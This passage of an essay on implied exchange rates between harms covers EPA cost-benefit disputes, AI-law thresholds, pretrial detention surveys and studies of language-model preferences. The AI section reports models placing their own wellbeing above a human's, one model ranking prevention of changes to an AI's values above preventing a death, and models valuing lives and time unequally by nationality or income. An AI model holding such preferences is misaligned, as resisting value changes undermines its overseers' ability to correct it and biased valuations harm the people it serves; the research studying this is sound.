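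EPA also complains that reductions in particles and ozone supplied most of the benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that a benefit counts whether or not the rule was meant to produce it. An analysis of the 55 mph speed limit that counted only the fuel saved would have left out the lives saved.

The case for including the benefits is strongest where they far exceed the cost. The 2024 soot limit cost about $600 million, so at a VSL of $14.1 million it breaks even by preventing about 43 deaths. EPA's highest estimate was 4,500. That estimate could be 100 times too high and the rule would still pass, so uncertainty is no reason to leave the benefits out. The turbine rule is a closer call, because the amounts are small and nobody knows where the new turbines will stand. EPA's complaint about national averages has some force there, but it justifies a wide range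 of estimates, and even a very wide range is more informative than a blank.

Leaving out benefits can also reverse an analysis's conclusion. Hubbell and Krupnick cite an earlier study of EPA's 2016 limits on emissions from oil and gas wells. Repeal looked worthwhile when only industry's savings were counted, but it would leave society worse off once the lost benefits were included.

### What has happened since

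The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email that extended the new wording from the turbine rule to all rules from EPA's air office. In February the agency repealed the 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions. Inside Climate News reported that it did so without weighing the harm to public health. The repeal would have passed a cost-benefit test on the 2024 figures anyway, because the benefits of the limits that EPA had been able to value in dollars were only half the costs.

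Opponents have limited legal means to force a reversal. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, says in Michigan Public's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that the agency must consider both costs and benefits, but no law specifies how. He also says that nobody can do a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis without trying to monetise both. Four environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, petitioned EPA to reconsider and strengthen the turbine rule. The agency's mid-2026 corrections, in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), dealt with technical and typographical errors.

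In June a federal appeals court left the 2024 soot limit in place, Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports. The court rejected challenges from Republican-led states and business groups, as well as the administration's own request to strike the limit down.

The largest test so far is the repeal of the 2024 carbon limits for power plants, which became final in September. When EPA proposed the repeal in June 2025, it still counted the health effects. Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025), a campaign group's summary, cites figures from the agency's tables of up to 1,100 extra deaths from soot and 120 from smog in 2035, and health costs of up to $130 billion by 2047, more than six times the savings to industry. In the fact sheet for the final rule, EPA (2026) claims savings of up to $310 billion, while GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*,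 by Congress's auditors, gives the agency's estimate as $160 billion in present value. The Natural Resources Defense Council has sued, and Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, accuse the agency of hiding the full impact.

Others have since done the calculation that EPA gave up. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal alone were worth more than double the agency's cost savings. It also estimated that the finished and proposed rollbacks for vehicles and power plants would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. Hubbell co-wrote both this study and the rebuttal, so the study is not a neutral check on the rebuttal. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes a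 separate analysis of the vehicle repeal, in which correcting EPA's assumptions and accounting errors turns a projected net benefit into a net loss of $670 billion.

### Deaths or dollars in AI law

Some new artificial intelligence laws appear to put a price on a life. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

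California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion implies a price of $20 million per person. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, which implies $10 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's definition. The changes doubled New York's implied price of a life, although their purpose was to align the two states' laws.

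Both figures fall within the health department's range for the VSL, $6.6 million to $21.5 million, but this isn't evidence that either legislature had a VSL in mind. A courier might require a signature for any parcel that weighs more than 20 kilograms or is worth more than $500. That wouldn't imply that the courier values a kilogram at $25, because the two limits identify parcels that need care for different reasons.

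Two harms have an exchange rate only if more of one can make up for less of the other. An either-or trigger doesn't allow this, as a few hypothetical incidents show. All of the incidents are of a kind that SB 53 covers, and none involves nonfatal injuries.

| Deaths | Property damage | Over California's line? | Total harm at $20 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | None | Yes | $1.02 billion |
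| None | $1.01 billion | Yes | $1.01 billion |
| 45 | $900 million | No | $1.8 billion |
| 50,000 | None | Yes | $1 trillion |

If the legislature had valued each death at $20 million and added up the harm, the incident with 45 deaths would be well over the line. Raising that incident's deaths to as many as 50 or its damage to as much as $1 billion makes no difference, so neither harm ever compensates for the other. The first two incidents and the one with 50,000 deaths are alike only in being over the line. The definition also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which is not a plausible measure of how bad each is.

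A developer whose model kills 45 people still faces the ordinary law on negligence and crime. A death toll under 50 affects only whether the risk falls within the act's definition of catastrophe.

A drafting record showing that someone derived one limit from the other could be better evidence of a price, as could a clause that added the two harms together. If California's statute had covered any incident in which property damage plus $20 million per death exceeded $1 billion, each additional death would have lowered the damage needed to cross the threshold by $20 million, and an auditor could have read the price from the text.

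## Weighing jail against crime without using money

Unlike California's AI law, American law on jail before trial requires courts to weigh the harm of jailing a defendant against the crimes that jail would prevent. An auditor could convert both harms to dollars, but could instead survey people on which is worse, because the same person could suffer either one.

The Supreme Court set the legal test in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), holding that the government may jail someone before trial to prevent future crimes when its interest in safety outweighs that person's interest in liberty. The court did not say how much safety is needed to outweigh a given amount of liberty. Stevenson and Mayson write in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022) that they know of no statute or court that ties a numerical probability of crime to a defined period.

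Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that no condition of release would keep others safe. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) cites a survey in which federal judges put that standard at about 75%. But the 75% describes how sure the judge must be, not how dangerous the defendant must be, so a judge can be 75% sure that a defendant poses a 5% risk.

To use risk scores, somebody has to set a cutoff for which scores count as high. Mayson notes in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that New Jersey lets judges detain people based solely on a risk tool's recommendation. The state uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the most common tool in state courts. In Kentucky, 8.6% of the people whom the PSA flagged for violence were rearrested on a violent charge within six months.

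### Asking people to choose

Stevenson and Mayson call their survey method relative harm valuation. Stevenson describes its steps in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a UVA Law podcast episode.

1. Respondents listed what would be hard about being in jail, and about being the victim of a crime.
2. They chose between two harms, such as a month in jail and a burglary. Anyone who preferred the month in jail then faced a longer stay, such as a year, and so on for a few rounds.
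3. They answered an open question about how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime.

The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault. Every question was about the respondent's own experience. Stevenson says that if the questions had been about a month in jail for "George", people would have assumed that George had done something wrong and would have cared less about him.

The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, reproduces the spread of answers.

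| Position among respondents | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

Stevenson and Mayson report very similar answers across race, gender and social class. In their summary for The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* (2021), they write that nearly a third of the sample had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had, and another third had been the victim of a crime or had a loved one who had. The medians in both groups almost matched the overall medians.

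A sister study, *From Damage Caps to Decarceration* (Bambauer and Roth, 2021), used the same kind of survey to judge prison sentences and did find a difference by gender. Women in that study were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, according to *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest essay by all four researchers.

Individual answers vary widely, even though the medians are similar across groups. For serious assault, the answers at the 10th and 90th percentiles differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Stevenson's statement that there is "a lot of agreement about how bad jail is" is true of the typical man and the typical woman, but not of two respondents picked at random.

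### Forty months in jail for one violent offence

A 2010 validation study of COMPAS found that 2.5% of the people in its highest-risk group had a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. If jail always prevented such offences, a court would have to jail 40 of these people for a month each to prevent one. The median respondent would accept only one month in jail to prevent one serious assault. By that standard, jailing the group does 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

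The 40 is the cost-loss rate, 1/t. It is the right rate to use here, rather than the net rate of 39, because jail is as bad for the person who would have offended as for the other 39. The criminologist Wheeler makes the same argument against counting only the harm to people detained needlessly in the blog post *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*. When a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, the cutoff C/L is 100%, so jailing someone for a month breaks even only if that person is certain to commit a serious assault during it.

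Studies of other tools seem to give much milder ratios until one accounts for the length of detention. Pollanen calculates a "Number Needed to Detain" from the share of defendants who go on to a violent arrest and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag someone who will offend than someone who won't. Multiplying the odds of offending by the likelihood ratio gives the odds for a flagged person. If 3% of defendants offend, the odds are 3 to 97, and a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 12 to 97. About 11% of flagged people would then offend, so preventing one offence takes nine detentions. It takes six if 5% offend and 13 if 2% do.

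Pollanen's 3% risk covers the whole period before trial, typically six to 24 months, so detention has to last that long to prevent it. Nine is therefore less of an improvement on 40 than it sounds.

| Group | Chance of a violent arrest | Months in jail per offence prevented |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, highest risk | 2.5% in one month | 40 |
| PSA, flagged for violence | 8.6% in six months | 70 |
| Pollanen's typical tool, if the period is six months | 11% in six months | 54 |

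These ratios are averages over everyone a tool flags, so the rate at the cutoff is worse than 40, 70 or 54. Pollanen also cites a study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang that compared randomly assigned judges. Releasing the defendants on whom judges disagreed raised violent crime by about half a percentage point, so judges detained about 200 of these defendants for each violent crime prevented.

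A more accurate tool would help, but when 3% of defendants offend, a violence flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts current tools at 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores can't close this gap because it doesn't change how the tool ranks people. Even if a flag were right half the time over six months, detaining flagged people for that period would mean 12 months in jail for each offence prevented. The Appeal article's break-even example is a two-week detention of someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time.

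### Could better data close the gap?

Police don't make an arrest for every violent crime, so 2.5% is too low. If they make an arrest for one violent offence in four, the true risk is 10% and the ratio falls to ten. It falls to one only if 39 of every 40 violent offences go without an arrest. The figures also leave out the people judges jailed, who were probably more dangerous than those released. Doubling the risk from 2.5% to 5% to allow for this still leaves a ratio of 20.

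Arrest data can also exaggerate the risk. Pollanen describes two hypothetical groups in which 3% of people commit violent offences. The police watch one group more closely, so its innocent members collect more prior arrests, and a tool that counts prior arrests flags more of them. The same cutoff then leads to 1.6 detentions per offence prevented in the less policed group and 9.1 in the heavily policed one.

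The severity of the offence matters too. Violent arrests range from scuffles, which are less serious than the assault in the survey, to killings. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence, on the grounds that almost anyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. Suppose a murder counts as 40 years in jail and every other violent offence as one month. Then about one in 12 of the offences prevented would have to be a murder for the highest-risk COMPAS group to break even. If one in 100 were a murder, the ratio would fall from 40 to about seven.

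Detention may also prevent less crime than the calculation assumes. Writing for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) argues in *Research roundup* that even a day in jail makes people more likely to be arrested later and to miss court. The judge study that Pollanen cites found the opposite for violent crime, though the difference was only half a point. If jail caused half as many later offences as it prevents, the ratio would double to 80.

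### Can the survey bear this weight?

The choice of the median to summarize the survey matters more than most of the corrections above. A respondent at the 90th percentile would spend 3.5 years (42 months) in jail to avoid a serious assault. At that rate, 40 months in jail per assault prevented is just acceptable. So about one respondent in ten gave an answer that supports jailing the whole high-risk group, if the offences prevented are as bad as a serious assault.

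The average depends on whether the answers are expressed as months per assault or assaults per month. The percentiles alone show that respondents would on average spend at least five months in jail to avoid an assault, which cuts the ratio to eight or less. But the same answers, inverted, show that respondents on average consider a month in jail as bad as at least four assaults, which raises the ratio to 160 or more. Each average gives most weight to the people with extreme answers in its own direction. The median avoids this problem because it is one month to one assault either way.

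Some answers also look unreliable. At the 90th percentile, people would spend longer in jail to avoid a burglary than a robbery, although robbery involves force or threat and a burglar may never meet the victim. The typical respondent equated a robbery with one day in jail according to the Inquest essay, but three days according to the article. The opening question may also influence the answers. Stevenson's example begins with a month in jail, which is also the median answer for assault. The opening question can't fully explain the answers, though, because the median for burglary was 30 times lower.

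Most respondents have presumably never been in jail and may not be able to imagine it. People with experience of jail gave similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but that group includes people who know jail only through a relative. A survey of people after their release from jail, along with people who had recently been assaulted, would be more convincing.

Stevenson also extrapolates that a month in jail would have to prevent 30 burglaries, 10 robberies or one serious assault. The first two figures assume that the 30th day is as bad as the first. They are too high if the first night is the worst, and may be too low if a person loses a job or a home after a week. The ratio of 40 avoids this problem because the median respondent equated an assault with a whole month.

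### Whose harm counts

Stevenson and Mayson suspect that the main reason for the gap is that judges, lawmakers and the public care less about people in jail than about victims of crime. Someone who accepts the survey's median and still thinks it right to jail the whole high-risk group must give a detainee's suffering about 1/40 of the welfare weight of a victim's.

One defence of a lower weight is that defendants have probably done something wrong. Stevenson and Mayson reply that pretrial detention isn't punishment, and the law presumes defendants innocent. They admit that the defence has some force, particularly when the defendant has credibly threatened a specific person. In an earlier article, Mayson tests it by imagining a state that runs people's criminal records through a risk tool when they renew their driving licences, and jails anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next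 six months. Most people would object, yet Florida's pretrial tool puts defendants with that risk in its high-risk group. Mayson finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat defendants differently from equally dangerous people who haven't been accused of a crime.

Another defence is that time in jail before trial often counts towards a later sentence. If half of detainees would have served the month anyway, the extra harm halves and the ratio is 20. In *The Trouble with Time Served*, Ferzan objects that people who are acquitted or whose cases are dismissed get no credit, and that the credit lets the state avoid facing the full consequences of detention.

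The survey also leaves out costs to taxpayers, detainees' families and neighbours who fear crime. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, gives a fuller list of costs and benefits and notes gaps in the evidence on their size. Stevenson and Mayson expect the omitted costs to fall on both sides. Taxpayers' costs mostly count against jail. In Wheeler's example, detaining a defendant for 90 days costs the state $4,700, and a released defendant has a 30% chance of committing a crime that costs society $10,000. Release is better at any risk below 47%, even before counting harm to the detainee. Fear of crime counts in favour of jail, but to close a 40-to-one gap, an assault would have to harm everyone else combined at least 39 times as much as its victim.

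### Where the cutoff sits in practice

The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction uses its own table to turn these into a recommendation about release or jail. Two counties can therefore use the same tool and imply different exchange rates, so an auditor should start with the table.

Judges don't have to follow the PSA's recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. Whether the file included the recommendation varied by defendant. Among 9,855 first arrests, judges set cash bail against the PSA's advice to release in 52.7% of cases when they had not seen the recommendation and 46.1% when they had.

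The gap suggests that judges give crime more weight than the counties' table does, but cash bail doesn't always mean jail, because some defendants pay it. Judges may also misjudge risk, as those in New York did, or be protecting themselves. Stevenson says on the UVA Law podcast that a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime can get bad press or lose the job, whereas nobody can identify a detainee who would have committed no crime if released.

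To separate the crimes that bail could prevent from those it couldn't, Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types:

- *safe*, who would not be rearrested whatever the judge decides
- *preventable*, who would be rearrested only if released without bail
- *hopeless*, who would be rearrested either way
- *backlash*, who would be rearrested only if the judge sets bail

Bail prevents crime only among the *preventable*. Imai and colleagues propose specifying how bad each decision and each crime is, and they allow an extra term, "regret", for needless harshness. In the COMPAS example, suppose regret makes needlessly jailing someone for a month twice as bad as jailing someone who would have offended. One assault would then have to be as bad as 79 months in jail, instead of 40 without regret, to justify detaining the group.

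### Jailing nobody for risk alone

Some critics reject weighing jail against crime at all. Mayson recalls that a generation ago, many held that no probability of future crime could justify detention. Today's reformers mostly accept detention for dangerousness. In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues that the debate has concentrated on danger and neglected the constitutional right to liberty before trial, so that detention has become the default.

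If the right not to be detained without guilt is absolute, there is no exchange rate to find, and a cutoff of 50% is as wrong as one of 2.5%. *Salerno* rejected that view as a matter of law, and most people accept some detention without guilt, such as quarantine. Stevenson says that she and Mayson weighed costs and benefits because the courts' own test requires it, not because they favour that approach. Someone who believes in an absolute right can still use their result as evidence that the present system fails even by its defenders' own standard.

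A strong right can also give way when the danger is specific and severe. Danielle Citron, who clerked for the trial judge in Salerno's case, says on the podcast that a white hearse appeared outside the judge's house as a threat. A judge who weighs evidence like that is not relying on a group average, and Stevenson and Mayson accept that the facts of a particular case may show enough danger to justify detention.

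## Exchange rates elicited from language models

A hospital or insurer can describe a case to a language model in words and ask it what to do, but the model has no written cutoff from which an auditor could calculate an exchange rate. Researchers have instead asked models to choose between two outcomes and calculated a rate from the answers, much as Stevenson and Mayson did with survey respondents. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 23 models. Its best-known result is that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

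### From pairwise choices to a rate

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers describe each outcome in a short sentence. To find an exchange rate, they use quantities of a good, such as a number of lives from a particular country.
2. They show the model two outcomes, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and accept only A or B as an answer. They repeat the question, usually ten times, and also swap the order of the options.
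3. They give each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that outcome. Because answers vary, each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance of picking x over y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the normal distribution's running total. It gives 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows.
4. For each good, they fit a curve through the utilities of its different quantities, U(N) = a × ln N + b.
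5. They find quantities of two goods that have the same utility, and the ratio between those quantities is the exchange rate.

The model would choose each option half the time at the quantities found in step 5, so those quantities describe the marginal case of a hypothetical choice.

An invented model chooses between saving people from country X and people from country Y. Its curves are 0.5 × ln N + 1.0 for X and 0.5 × ln N + 0.2 for Y.

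| Lives saved | Utility, country X | Utility, country Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.30 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 3.65 |

One life from X has a utility of 1.00. The curve for Y reaches 1.00 at ln N = 1.6, or about five lives, so the exchange rate is five to one. If every σ is 1, this model picks one life from X over one life from Y 71% of the time, so a five-to-one rate can come from a fairly mild preference.

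### How a flat curve produces an extreme rate

When the two curves have the same slope, a, the exchange rate is e^(0.8/a), where 0.8 is the gap between the curves. In the next table, the gap stays at 0.8 and only the slope changes.

| Slope (a) | How often the model picks ten lives over one from the same country | Lives from Y equal to one from X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 5 |
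| 0.25 | 66% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 2,981 |

All four models pick country X 71% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, but they differ in how much they respond to the number of people saved. The model in the last row hardly distinguishes ten lives from one, so it takes 2,981 lives from Y to offset its mild preference for saving one life from X. Reporting that the model values one life from X as much as 2,981 from Y would misrepresent its weak response to numbers as an extreme prejudice.

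If the researchers had asked about at most 1,000 lives, the figure of 2,981 would also be an extrapolation. Mazeika and colleagues drop any good whose utilities fit the curve badly, which guards against a poor fit within the tested range but not beyond it. A simple check is to offer the model the calculated trade and see whether it picks each side about half the time.

The exchange rate also depends on the quantity when the two curves have different slopes. If the slope for Y were 0.4 instead of 0.5, one life from X would equal 7.4 from Y, but 100 lives from X would equal about 2,340 from Y, or about 23 for each life from X. Any single published rate for such a pair therefore depends on the quantity the researchers used for the comparison.

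### What GPT-4o's choices implied

Mazeika and colleagues first tested whether the models' choices were consistent enough to be described by a utility function. They looked for cycles among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In a cycle, a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

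The exchange rates implied by GPT-4o's choices put the value of lives in the United States well below that of lives in China, and the value of lives in China below that of lives in Pakistan. About ten Christian lives were equivalent to one atheist life. The model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American, measured in years of healthy life, although it is unclear what a healthy year would be for a program. Asking GPT-4o directly may produce a denial that it prefers one country's people to another's.

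The order of the countries is better supported than the size of the gaps between them. The question also presents the two options as observations about the world, without saying that the people in the rejected option die, so a model could treat them as two pieces of news and favour the more surprising one, or the one that suggests better hospitals in a poor country. A test of whom a model would save should state what happens to both groups under each option and check whether the exchange rate stays the same.

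Averaging over the order of the options can also hide a position bias that affects individual decisions. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often picked whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference, and the utilities did fit better after averaging. But if a hospital lists two patients in a prompt and the model favours the first, the order of the list decides who gets the bed.

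### Tests on newer models

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the first stages with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices, so the consistency wasn't peculiar to the models of early 2025. Zhou and Ackerman used the utilities to rank outcomes rather than to compare exchange rates.

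The *AI Values Dashboard* from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Utility Engineering* team worked, covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model chooses which of two people, companies or countries it trusts more or would rather see gain influence. The files behind the dashboard have "exchange rates" in their names, but the questions contain no quantities. The results are Elo scores, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the model picks one option ten times as often as the other, which isn't the same as a ten-to-one exchange rate. For example, the invented model with a slope of 0.8 picks ten lives over one about nine times in ten, but another model could pick 11 lives over ten just as often.

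*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found much less consistency when it posed trade-offs specific to AI systems. It tested 48 combinations of seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and several categories of trade-off. Only four combinations (8.3%) showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable preference structure. A model can therefore rank a wide range of outcomes consistently and still have no stable exchange rate between two particular things.

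### One model, several rates

In practice, a model usually makes choices in the course of some other task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes the choices. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 choices in five contexts: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and as a question with no surrounding task. Models could reason briefly before answering.

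One experiment ranked 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy. The other repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and the AI's own survival. Together they produced more than 1.2 million choices.

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means an identical order). Even so, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and rankings were least stable for animals, human lives and the AI's own survival. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing the video script and in no region in the other contexts.

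For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median ratio was 2.47, and across models it ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama to 3.68 for Claude. For money against human lives it was 1.89, so the dollar equivalent of a life could nearly double from one context to another.

The figure of 2.47 is larger than the typical change because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ through random error alone. The average shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. But random error is unlikely to explain most of that shift. In the country experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the answers.

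Their exchange rate also differs from the one that Mazeika and colleagues calculated, because it divides one utility by another, after setting the utility of "no change" to zero, and doesn't use curves for quantities. In the invented example, if a news context raised the utility of one life from X by 40%, from 1.0 to 1.4, the ratio of utilities would rise 1.4-fold, from 5 to 7, while the number of lives from Y equal to one from X would rise 2.2-fold, from 5 to 11. The 2.47 therefore can't serve as a margin of error for GPT-4o's figure of ten American lives.

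The variation across contexts undermines the idea that a model has a single rate. Mazeika and colleagues tested stability by translating the questions, rewording them, changing the punctuation, and putting long software logs before them, and the utilities stayed highly correlated. But none of those changes altered the task, and a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid can stay high while the rate between two kinds of lives changes a lot. The bare question isn't a neutral average either, since only the Reddit post differed more from the other contexts. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore state the context that produced it.

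An audit of a language model's exchange rates should state the date on which the model was tested. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave GPT-4o a trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The share of answers in favour of the sacrifice fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt and the same model. The paper suggests that unseen changes in how OpenAI runs its models may cause such shifts.

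### What models pay for hotel rooms

Economists estimate what people would pay for one feature of a product by having them choose between versions that differ in several features and in price. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models acting as travel assistants. Each model chose one room from each of 240 pairs of hotel rooms. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each feature and the price affected these choices. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of a dollar gives the amount the language model would pay for it.

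The table compares some of the results, in Hong Kong dollars a night, with those from an earlier study of human guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The choices of all three models implied a willingness to pay far more than people would for the club and free cancellation, and less for the view. The figure for the club was high partly because its description was long, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description to a few words, Llama's figure fell from 1,874 to 864. A hotel could thus raise the amount an assistant will pay for a feature by writing more about it.

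Information about the user had larger effects. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's figure for the club rose to 92,562 dollars, in a study where no room cost more than 3,200. Price hardly affected Gemini's choices, which is reasonable if someone else is paying. The rate is calculated by dividing by the effect of price, so, as with the flat utility curves, a denominator close to zero produced an absurd result. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, and no rate could be calculated. Reusens and colleagues also dropped several smaller models, partly because these models kept picking the first option or appeared to prefer higher prices, so the published rates don't show how they would spend a traveller's money.

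### What models think an hour is worth

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, asked GPT-4o to rank 13 driving options that differed in cost, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. They varied the purpose of the trip and the driver's income, age, sex and education. The average value GPT-4o placed on an hour was close to the human average, but it varied less with circumstances, especially income, than it does for people. As with people, the value also depended on the price of each minute saved in the options, so whoever chooses the options influences the estimate.

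*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a given payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. The prompts differed only in the user's country (193 in all) and the size of the payment, which rose from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps. On average, the answer switched from no to yes at $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa.

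The averages hide large differences between models. GLM-5.2 accepted $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans, while Mistral Large 3 accepted $18.50 and $16.50. Under one of three wordings, Mistral gave $25, the highest figure allowed, for every country. Average income explained more than 80% of the differences between countries for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In effect, those two models price an hour by what the person could earn, much as a hospital would if it based each patient's VSL on income. An airline that used GLM-5.2 to settle claims for delays would pay the average African passenger about a sixth of what it paid the average European.

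GPT-4o's choices about lives favoured Pakistan over the United States, while the choices about time favoured rich countries. These results come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's bias about one harm carries over to another.

### Is there a model's value of a statistical life?

None of these studies estimates a VSL. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote life stories that differed in income, age at death and other details, and asked roughly 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4, prompted to answer as an American, made the same choices.

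When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its trade-off between income and a longer life was about 45% above the human figure, calculated by dividing the estimate for longevity by the estimate for income. When the model reasoned first, the trade-off was about 127% above, a statistically significant difference. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would pick but worse at matching how they weighed extra years against income. The model's answers also depended heavily on the order of the stories. Without reasoning, showing a story first had an effect five times as large as it did for people, and in the opposite direction.

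This falls short of a value of a statistical life (VSL) in two ways. The stories fix the age at death, whereas a VSL concerns small changes in the risk of dying. The model was also predicting what Americans want for themselves, which may differ from how it would spend a hospital's budget on other people.

An auditor could estimate a VSL more directly with the step-by-step offers that He and colleagues used. The model would act as an official deciding whether to fund a measure that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people. The auditor would raise the cost per person until the model refused. If it approved at $890 and refused at $910, its VSL would be about $9 million. The prompt would have to specify who pays, because a model has no money of its own to give up. The auditor would also need to repeat the test in several contexts.

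### From stated choices to enacted ones

A rate calculated from hypothetical questions matters most if the model also applies it when it triages patients, approves claims or refuses requests. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that models do this. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. But the painting question is also hypothetical, and up to 40% of the answers did not match the fitted utilities.

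Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the quality of a model's work depends on how much it favours the outcome. Each model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Panels of three language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

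The models' own rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. Work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. The test could detect differences in quality, since adding a plea to try hard won 76.8% of the time, and work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

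That is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals that models pursue, but weaker evidence about triage, where the task itself is to choose between people. A model that works no harder to save Pakistani lives than American ones could still put one group ahead of the other when asked for a ranking. Zhou and Ackerman summarise research by Slama and colleagues that is closer to triage. In that research, models' preferences matched their advice on charitable donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So the rates may carry over to some decisions and not others, and an auditor can't tell which without looking at the decisions.

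### Auditing the decisions themselves

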